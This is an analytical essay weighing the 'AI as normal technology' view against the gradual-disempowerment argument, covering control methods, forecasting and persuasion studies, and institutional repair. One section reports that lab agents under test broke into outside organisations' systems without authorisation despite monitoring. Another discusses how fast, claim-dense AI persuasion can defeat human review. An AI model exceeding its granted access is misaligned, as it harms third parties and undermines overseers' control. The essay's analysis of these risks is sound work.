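Kulveit's group could describe the same year with no one abusing power. Elections take place on schedule, crime is down, and benefits arrive faster. Ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. The oversight board still meets, but it needs more AI to review what the AI has done. Citizens have also lost bargaining power. If other taxes held up, a strike that stopped half of all wages for a month would have cost the state about 30% of that month's revenue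 at the start, but only about 12.5% at year 15. By then the police could also predict and contain the protests with far fewer officers, so there would be fewer who might side with the strikers.

The two descriptions differ once someone tries to undo the change. Suppose that in year 16 voters elect a party that promises to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor could expect the party to succeed, with difficulty. The remaining tax officials and police officers control AI, which is the kind of work Narayanan and Kapoor predict for people, and could change suppliers or switch a system off.

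Kulveit's group would expect the party to fail. For years, few people have trained as tax inspectors because they expected machines to do the job. The treasury cannot afford to lose the two companies, and rival states have kept their automated systems. On this description, the officials can approve what the systems propose but can no longer run the state without them.

The disagreement is therefore about what the remaining 2,000 officials can do, and no figure in the table measures that. In year 15, the state still needs its people to some extent, since it takes a quarter of its revenue from wages and employs 9,000 police officers. Kulveit's argument for a permanent loss requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role. Much of the structural description of year 15 is a forecast of what would follow by year 30, and Narayanan and Kapoor may well decline to forecast that period.

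### The joint statement of November 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote a statement, published in Asterisk, of what they agree on with people who expect AI to transform the world very quickly. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft, which Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland revised until it represented their views.

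The statement depends on the concept of "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that does virtually everything top humans do at least as well, and faster and more cheaply. The eleven points follow.

1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology.
2. If companies built strong AGI soon and put it to use, it would not be a normal technology.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
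4. AI may still regularly fail at mundane tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved AI alignment.
7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
8. Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial.
9. Governments must build the capacity to follow and understand the AI industry.
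10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself out of public view, would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

The structural authors did not take part in the statement, so it does not commit them to anything. It also does not mention inequality, concentration of power or democratic decline, the harms that both they and Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. The signatories were mainly trying to settle a dispute about the pace and power of AI, but several of their points bear on the structural view.

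The first point rests on the signatories' expectation that, before strong AGI, people who lose a task to AI will probably be able to switch to another. If so, most people will keep earning wages and institutions will keep needing them, which leaves much of implicit alignment in place until strong AGI arrives. Kulveit's group could reply that institutions may stop depending on people well before machines surpass them at everything.

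The *AI 2027* team leaves some room for that reply in a footnote. They think AI might cease to be normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if a long time passes between AI that matches top humans at many jobs and AI that matches them at nearly all. Much of what Kulveit's group describes could happen in that interval. The footnote gives the *AI 2027* team's view, so it is not a concession by Narayanan and Kapoor.

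On the second point, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They think the framework could remain helpful if strong AGI comes more slowly, but they place its arrival beyond what anyone can reasonably foresee. The concession leaves the slow route unresolved, which is the one that worries Kulveit's group, and the structural argument does not need a fast arrival.

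Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work, but that people would still have plenty to do in controlling AI and deciding how to use it. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. These expectations contradict the structural premise that AI will become a competitive substitute in nearly every role, unless that happens more than fifty years from now.

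The seventh point seems to help the structural view most. All five signatories oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, including government decision-making, data centres, nuclear weapons and technology companies. The invented state probably breaks this rule by year 15. But it could comply on paper by having an official sign every decision, because a rule about autonomy does not cover an official who can no longer judge what the system recommends. The *AI 2027* signatories add that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI later, once it has been rigorously proven to be aligned or adequately controlled. Kulveit's group would object to that too, since it holds that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

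The two sides can more easily agree on the points about auditing and government capacity. Kulveit's group wants governments or researchers to track AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. An agency with the expertise that the ninth point calls for could collect these figures. The tenth point is harder for the structural authors to accept. The signatories do not want companies to force AI into everything as fast as possible, but they regard its spread as generally good. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes that spread as the way people lose influence.

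### Can someone hold both views?

In the guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers against looking for a middle position, because someone who mixes worldviews risks ending up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They were discussing mixtures of their view with *AI 2027*, which rests on a very different understanding of how technology changes society.

Nobody seems to have asked Narayanan and Kapoor the structural version of the question. Their essay answers Kasirzadeh by name, and they thank her for taking part in a workshop on AI and democratic freedoms where they received comments on it. Their passage on systemic risks does not mention *Gradual Disempowerment*, published three months earlier. In September 2025 they counted eight to ten moderated conversations over the past year, and they had debated Kokotajlo and Lifland. A brief search found no direct exchange between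 either of them and Kulveit's group, though one may exist. What each side would say about the invented state is therefore an inference from its writings.

The warning can be tested against the guide, where Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who shares their causal understanding of AI and society holds the normal-technology thesis. Kulveit's group shares much of that understanding. It also thinks the effects come when organisations deploy AI, and it looks for causes in markets, laws and habits more than in the design of the machines. But Narayanan and Kapoor think people can intervene at many points, while Kulveit's group expects people to lose the ability to intervene there as AI spreads.

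Narayanan and Kapoor also consider it coherent to accept their arguments about the economy but not those about safety, because the two sets overlap little. By the same reasoning, someone could expect AI to spread over several decades and also expect people to lose their influence by the end, because the speed of diffusion is a separate question from the direction of structural change.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives grounds for a fair objection to combining slow adoption with a loss of human control. Adoption is slow partly because organisations demand reliability and regulators demand safety, and those demands also keep people in control. It may be inconsistent to assume strong institutions when explaining why AI spreads slowly and weak ones when predicting where it leads.

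Kulveit's group partly answers this by pointing out that governments regulate human labour heavily, through minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems face few equivalent costs. The same institutions could therefore slow the adoption of AI in a hospital and still make it cheaper for an office to replace its clerks with AI. This argument becomes weaker as governments regulate AI more.

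Nobody can consistently believe both that organisations will need people to control AI and that they will come to manage without people, unless the two beliefs concern different periods. Someone could expect decades of normal technology followed by disempowerment without contradiction, but would have to explain what would make people unnecessary after so long.

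## Will people stay necessary and in control?

In Part II of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with far more advanced AI, where people still direct the machines and doing so is a large part of their work. Kulveit's group could accept this as a description of an intermediate period. The two sides disagree about whether it would last once organisations compete to operate with fewer people.

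### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view, common among writers who fear superintelligence, that species sit on a single scale of intelligence with future AI far beyond humans. They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species this way. They prefer to separate capability, or what a system can do, from the power to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate, so they are already "superintelligent" compared with people without technology.

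The fear of losing control rests on two claims, that rising capability gives AI systems more power and that powerful systems escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, so people have to either keep capable systems from gaining power or keep powerful systems from escaping control. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a very capable system, and they work on alignment so that a powerful system will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to limit the system's power, and they expect much less of alignment.

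"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. It makes an exception for chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but attributes this to speed, which it says matters in few other areas. Where speed does matter, as in nuclear reactor control, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people keep control of the whole.

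This comparison better supports the claim that people can stay in control than the claim that they will stay necessary. With good tools, a person can check a system they couldn't understand unaided. But a chess player can also match the machine by always deferring to it, and nobody would need to employ that player.

### Control as a job

Discussions of control tend to focus on two extremes. Developers can rely on alignment and leave safety decisions to the AI, or they can require a person to approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor give both a very limited role. Requiring approval for every action loses most of the benefit of automation, so they expect an organisation that reviews each action carefully to lose out to a competitor with a less safe product.

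They find more promise in the methods between these extremes, many of which engineers already use for other machines. Auditors can test a system before an organisation adopts it and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. A fail-safe puts a broken system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops one that crosses a set limit. Regulators added new circuit breakers to stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading apparently played a part. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, gives each program only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible. Some newer methods use AI to control AI, for instance by having a simple, reliable system supervise a more capable one.

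Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of this kind of control. Work has changed in a similar way before. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual labour, while factory staff today monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. Truck drivers, as the researcher Karen Levy has described, also inspect the vehicle twice a day, look after the freight and do paperwork at the terminal. AI will take over those tasks much later than motorway driving.

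People will also have to specify what they want, which is a large part of the effort in outsourced software projects. For example, at its developer conference in May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not defined what counted as human intervention. They also thought the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods on some tasks. The long prompt and the long periods of independent work both fit a future in which people write the specification and machines do the rest.

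In June 2026, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) extended the argument to programmers. It describes software development as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses the middle layer, but Narayanan and Kapoor think better capabilities alone will not automate the other two. They consider the evidence already sufficient to reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI crosses some capability threshold, even in fields with few regulatory barriers.

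A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, questions the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and the post asks what role is left for brains if machines take over that work too. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay partly answers this. Automating a task lowers its cost and value, and people move to tasks that haven't been automated, including new ones, so they would still be needed even if AI one day did everything they do now. This assumes that people will do some of the new tasks better or more cheaply than AI. The main such task that Narayanan and Kapoor propose is controlling AI, so their case that people stay necessary depends on control remaining human work.

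### What competition does to the people who check

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, supported by regulation, to keep people checking AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Kulveit's group replies that competition rewards organisations for replacing people, including those who do the checking. An invented insurer, with illustrative numbers, shows when each side would be right.

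The insurer settles claims with AI. A human check costs £5 a claim and catches three quarters of the AI's mistakes, each of which costs the insurer £500. If the AI gets 2% of claims wrong, checking every claim saves an average of £7.50 a claim (0.02 × 0.75 × £500), £2.50 more than the check costs. Dropping the checks would therefore lose the insurer money, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Now suppose a better model halves the error rate. The check then saves only £3.75 a claim, and an insurer that keeps it spends £1.25 a claim more than a rival that drops it. An insurer would save the same amount by dropping the check with the old model if half the cost of each mistake fell on customers who never appeal. A regulator could restore the incentive to check the old model's work by making the insurer pay for the whole mistake. With the better model, a rule requiring the checks would only add costs,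 and insurers would have a reason to lobby against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would not have the insurer check every claim anyway. Suppose monitoring software picks out the riskiest tenth of claims, and these contain half of the mistakes. With the better model, checking only that tenth costs 50p per claim settled and saves about £1.90. Checking is still worth the money, and the insurer meets any reasonable standard of oversight with a tenth of the checkers. Both predictions have then come true at the same firm, since the AI is under control and the firm needs far fewer people.

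Whether the same would hold for a whole economy depends partly on how much there is to control. If cheap settlement led people to insure ten times as many things, the insurer would need as many checkers as before. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast seems to depend on such growth, which the history of factories gives some reason to expect. The growth would have to continue as monitoring improved.

The normal-technology account is strongest where mistakes are visible, the organisation that made them bears the consequences, and people catch errors that automated checks miss. Aviation and self-driving cars come close to meeting these conditions. The structural-risk argument is strongest where AI can check work nearly as well as people can and harm is spread thinly or falls on outsiders, so that an organisation can drop its human checkers without customers noticing. Many offices probably fall between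 these cases, and an industry can shift from one to the other as AI improves, so the need for people today is limited evidence that they will stay necessary.

Competition between countries could add to the pressure, though Kapoor and Narayanan doubt it. They argue that careless adoption mostly causes accidents at home, so governments have their own reasons to prevent them. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did and which met a powerful backlash in many countries. They add that talk of a race between the United States and China has been about developing models, and that they have seen no matching rush to adopt AI haphazardly. But the comparison with nuclear power covers only accidents. A tax office that replaces its staff with reliable software causes no accident, so there may be no backlash. The essay also sets aside military AI, where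 rivalry between states is probably hardest to resist.

### What employers have done so far

The share of US firms that reported using AI in a Census Bureau survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). At that pace, it would take about thirteen more years for every firm to use AI, although adoption seldom proceeds at a constant rate. The survey counts a firm that uses AI for one minor task the same as a firm that has reorganized around AI, so it doesn't measure how much work has moved from people to AI.

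The wider economy also looked ordinary. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan summarised the evidence that had persuaded Thompson of their view of the labour market: growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

The main evidence on the other side concerns young workers. The Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen compared employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Because this gap is relative, part of it could come from growth elsewhere, and it does not mean that AI destroyed 19% of those jobs.

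Economists disagree about the cause. Technology companies hired heavily after the pandemic and cut back in 2022 as interest rates rose, before most employers had used chatbots, and that slump would have hurt young programmers with or without AI. To account for this, the original 2025 version of the study compared workers within the same firm, and it still found a gap after excluding technology firms. This makes a slump confined to one industry a weaker explanation, but it does not prove that AI is the cause, because occupations exposed to AI may differ from others in unmeasured ways.

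Narayanan and Kapoor can treat the gap as the loss in specific occupations that they predicted. It poses more of a problem for their account of control. A senior employee can check an AI's work because she once did that work herself, often as a junior. If firms stop hiring juniors, in fifteen years they will have fewer people who can check AI's work, whatever the demand for it. Kulveit's group similarly argues that people stop investing in skills they think AI will replace.

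A paper from the Carnegie Endowment reduces the argument over jobs to two questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strong the forces that create new jobs are. It counts Narayanan, Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu among "the patient", and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among "the alarmed". The structural argument requires both that AI become reliable at these tasks and that the forces creating new jobs be weak. Even if AI became reliable at nearly everything, institutions would still depend on people as long as new human jobs kept appearing, and implicit alignment would survive in some form.

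### Agents that exceeded their authority

AI laboratories know more about controlling AI than almost any of their customers, so their own record is a fair test of whether the methods work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each acknowledged that agents under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations without the company's authorisation. In one case the victim made the break-in public before the laboratory had traced it to its own agents. Both companies then temporarily suspended some of their training or testing.

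These failures involved isolation, restricted access and monitoring, which are the methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They could reply that the laboratories applied the methods badly. Anthropic said that it had misconfigured its tests, and better configuration is an ordinary engineering task. The agents were also working on security exercises, and we can learn little from those about software that settles insurance claims. But the reply weakens the claim that the market will supply good control on its own, because these companies had strong commercial reasons to avoid the embarrassment and still failed. Some of the harm also fell on organisations that had not agreed to the tests.

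The suspensions are evidence against the competitive-pressure argument, since an extreme version of it would not predict that two fierce competitors would each give up time in a race they both care about. But a suspension of some weeks after a public scandal is a much smaller sacrifice than keeping expensive staff for decades when no scandal threatens. Gradual disempowerment also does not require an AI that disobeys, so even perfect control of every agent would not have weakened the argument of Kulveit's group.

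### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that could show whether people are nearing the limit of their usefulness. They think that people in many areas already perform about as well as possible, because chance affects events in ways that no analysis can remove. So they predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially if those teams have simple automated tools. They are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, where events called 70% likely don't happen about 70% of the time.

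At the start of 2026 the prediction seemed to be holding. Metaculus (2026), a platform on which people compete to forecast events, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI forecasting in 2026*, collects results from the quarterly contests between the professionals and AI entrants from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The professionals outscored the AI side in all four, by 11.3 points in the first and 20 in the last. The difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold in every quarter except the last of 2024.

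That changed quickly. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, and found several systems statistically indistinguishable from them. A system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute warns that it has to extrapolate from human forecasts last collected in 2024, and that the results fit parity better than superiority.

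Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, criticised the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although randomised trials have found that teams beat individuals. Some of the questions had little to do with geopolitics, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. The company also suspects the AI systems of copying, because an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by 11 August none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark had beaten those prices after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median had not beaten them either, so this finding does not favour people over AI systems.

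On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner. The questions covered the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres.

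This result does not meet the terms of the prediction. Only some of the questions were about politics, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and did not work in teams. The cup also lasted only four months, so it did not test the longer-range forecasts that matter to many institutions. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such wins are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head ones. Even so, the prediction looks much less secure than it did in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, and a fair test would let the superforecasters work together.

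Much depends on how close people already are to the limit of forecasting accuracy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander makes a rough estimate on a scale where the average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. He puts professional superforecasters at about 35, the best AI at about 30 and the best human team at 40 to 50. From comparisons with past advances, such as the progress of chess computers since they first beat the world champion, he infers that AI might eventually reach between 56 and 85. This would mean that if a market gave an event a 50% chance and the event then happened, the best possible AI would have given it 54% to 62%. He warns that some of the numbers are guesses. If they are roughly right, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could fail by a modest margin, and the dispute would then be about what "meaningfully" means.

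The structural argument doesn't depend on AI outperforming people. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. At those prices, a ministry has little reason to keep its analysts once AI forecasts as well as they do. Equal performance would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but would still remove the need for people, which weakens the prediction as evidence that people will stay necessary.

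People may keep an advantage in judging what a decision would cause. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Most policy depends on conditional forecasts, which belong to the deciding layer of Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on these, and experts told Alexander that it probably still trails the best superforecasters. The same experts expect AI to improve gradually at conditional forecasting.

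### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They deliberately included self-interest because earlier tests had asked people whether they believed a claim, which requires no sacrifice, or whether they would give up a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. They argued that neither kind of test shows that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

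*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison of human and AI persuaders so far, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to champion debaters who had chosen the topics themselves and could win up to £1,000.

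| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The shifts are measured relative to a chat unrelated to politics. The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

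In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues tested an AI against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

The AI clearly outperformed trained people, and in the last experiment it led people to act, though not against their own interest in the sense that Narayanan and Kapoor meant. They had already discounted a test with a £20 charity donation, so a donation of up to £1 cannot count. The human persuaders also had no AI to help them, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the experiment does not show how the AI compares with people who use such tools. The results therefore do not contradict the prediction as worded.

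The reasoning behind it holds up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor thought people were already close to the limit in persuasion and that speed rarely matters outside domains like chess. In these conversations, speed seems to have given the AI its advantage. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when slowed.

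The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. All the conversations were in text, between strangers, and a trusted friend or a good doctor might do better than the canvassers.

For human control, the more worrying result is that participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An official's review of an AI's recommendations can fail if he is convinced by a long, fast case full of claims and has no time to check it, even if the AI never talks him into harming himself. Holding the AI to human pace removed its advantage in the experiment, and a similar limit would fit with the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But it would also remove much of the speed that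 made the system worth buying, and an office that kept the limit would work more slowly than one without it.

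## Can institutions correct the damage in time?

Organisations that give up human checks to save time or money will do some damage. Whether it lasts depends on whether courts, voters, unions and regulators notice and repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement that the slow harms are "unlikely to be existential" relies on such repair, because a harm that people can undo is by definition not existential. If the damage also destroys the means of repair, it could become permanent. The dispute over how severe these harms are is therefore largely a dispute over whether institutions can correct them.

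### The Industrial Revolution

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for the systemic harms is the Industrial Revolution. It crowded people into cities, where they faced harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and socialism and Marxism arose in response. Narayanan and Kapoor cover this in a single sentence and don't explain how or when conditions improved. The precedent shows that a normal technology can do great harm, but only what happened afterwards supports the view that such harm is survivable.

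The improvement was slow. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Wages began to grow in line with output only after the middle of the century. Some other historians think wages started to rise earlier, so the length of the lag is uncertain. By Allen's estimate, a girl who entered a mill at ten in 1800 would have been over fifty before wages kept pace with output, and many of the people harmed died before they could benefit from British society's recovery.

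Political reform took even longer. Parliament lifted its ban on trade unions in 1824 but restricted them again a year later. In 1833 it barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. Even after the reform of 1884, only about six in ten men could vote. Nearly all men, and most women over thirty, gained the vote in 1918, after a war for which the state had conscripted millions.

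Kulveit and colleagues accept that new technology has usually made people better off on the whole, but they argue that institutions served people only because they needed people. A strike could hurt a mill owner, and a state at war needed soldiers. Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. Labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60% for over a century, which suggests that the economy kept depending on people through electrification and computing. On this view, the nineteenth-century recovery doesn't show that people would recover again if machines could do the more complex work too.

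The history only partly fits this reply. Children in the mills had no vote and little power to strike. Campaigners such as the aristocrat Lord Ashley did much to win them protection, although adult workers also campaigned, partly because shorter hours for children would shorten their own.

Fear also helped bring about reform. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, English farm labourers smashed threshing machines. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that in 1831, constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect politicians who favoured extending the vote, which Parliament did the following year. Rioters can frighten people even if their labour has no value, as long as soldiers and police cannot easily stop them. Full automation would end workers' bargaining power, and if it extended to policing, it would also remove much of the fear. Sympathy could survive, but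 nobody knows how much reform it would produce alone.

### When damage weakens repair

An invented example, with arbitrary numbers, shows how much depends on whether damage weakens institutions' ability to repair it. Suppose AI does 7 points of new damage to a country's institutions every decade, while the institutions repair some of the damage that was there at the start of that decade. In country A they always repair half of it. In country B the share repaired starts at half but falls by one percentage point for each point of damage.

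| End of decade | Damage in country A | Damage in country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 22.6 |
| In the long run | 14.0 | Grows without limit |

Country B never recovers, because its institutions can repair at most 6.25 points of damage in a decade. Yet the two countries look much alike for thirty years. The growth of the damage in country B slows from 7 points in the first decade to less than 1 in the tenth, so an observer could easily conclude that the institutions were getting the problem under control, but the growth later speeds up again.

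Slower adoption would save country B. If AI added only 4 points of damage a decade, total damage would settle at 10 points. A shock could still push it above 40 points, where institutions would again repair less than AI added. This case resembles Kasirzadeh's account, in which a shock overwhelms a society that had been coping. The first case is closer to the account of Kulveit's group, because no single event causes the country's failure.

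Damage to real institutions does not come in points, and no one has measured how fast AI harms them or how fast they recover. But the example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion bears on severity. If diffusion is slow enough, even institutions that weaken under strain may keep up. Their argument does not establish how slow diffusion would have to be.

### Jedlička's missing resistance

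Repair may be stronger than structural-risk writers expect. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh both describe only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm leads to more harm, and leave out the feedback that would slow the process. He says they therefore depict a society that slides towards catastrophe with little opposition. He calls their scenarios technologically deterministic, a criticism Narayanan and Kapoor also make of people who expect superintelligence.

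He describes several social mechanisms, recurrent processes through which people and institutions change what a technology does. One is interpretation, in which people act on what they believe about a situation and their actions can change it. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. If the public blames AI for a round of layoffs, the backlash against AI is real even if managers had other reasons for the layoffs.

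Interpretation can then lead to mobilisation, when people who share a grievance organise. Jedlička cites the Swing Riots and the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI, and some protesters have gone on hunger strike or tried to spoil the data companies use to train their systems. He thinks today's displaced workers may be better placed to organise than the Luddites because many are highly skilled professionals.

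Opponents can organise too. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", the employees, suppliers and investors whose incomes depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their jobs or their autonomy. He also expects some people to become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others feel that AI restricts their freedom and resist it.

He also argues that countries will diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of companies, and the United States regulates AI comparatively lightly. He therefore doubts that the loss of influence would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit's group predicts. Early choices can make such differences last. In Britain, an 1846 act settled a contest between rival railway gauges, and in the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped the winning gauge replace more than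 twenty others.

Jedlička calls the largest reaction the "social singularity". It is an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that it transforms the world. For example, voters who believe that AI will soon make them superfluous might elect a government that halts the largest AI projects. Their belief would then have changed history before the technology could, and might have kept the prediction from coming true. Ordinary protest or slow regulation would not count, because the reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments control it.

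Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit's group, which does ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. The group answers that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would weaken resistance. But Jedlička is right that the group says little about open conflict. He notes that it expects AI-assisted security forces to prevent revolution, and that it treats this as one step in its scenario although a country's future would depend on it.

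Several of Jedlička's mechanisms could also make matters worse. AI-loyalists could win, and early choices are as likely to lock in a bad arrangement as a good one. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He adds that a failed uprising may strengthen those in power for decades, or permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, the error of judging only from cases that survived, so the fact that past societies often corrected themselves in time does not mean the next one will.

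His critique therefore gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it does not show that people would win the conflict. He does not estimate how likely any outcome is, and he allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

### The shell game

Kulveit thinks people are too easily reassured by the idea that someone will step in. He compares their reasoning to a shell game, in which a performer hides a pea under one of several shells and keeps moving them around. The pea is the hard part of the problem. Whenever he points out that one institution may stop serving people, the other person assumes that a different institution will solve it.

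Suppose that AI drives down wages. The state could tax AI companies and support everyone, but Kulveit would ask why a state that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes would keep supporting them. Voters could insist on it, though they would have to recognise their own interests while AI produces more and more of their culture. They could perhaps pay for independent newspapers and films, but the money would have to come from wages that AI has already driven down.

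The comparison gives us reason to ask why institutions would hold, though it does not prove that all of them would fail. Norway's handling of its oil wealth might suggest that a state could hold firm, but anyone making that argument would also need to explain what would keep the state committed to its citizens once they had little to offer it. Jedlička's resistance movements raise a similar question, since a strike works if employers need the strikers, and a revolt has a better chance if some of the soldiers refuse to shoot.

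*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, makes the same point from political history. It uses the sociologist Michael Mann's idea that power has four sources: economic, ideological, military and political. In the past, people who lost power in one could often use another. Popular movements and the threat of unrest could restore some balance when the rich captured the government, and a state that became more violent still needed people's labour. AI could weaken citizens in all four at once, leaving them with fewer ways to compensate.

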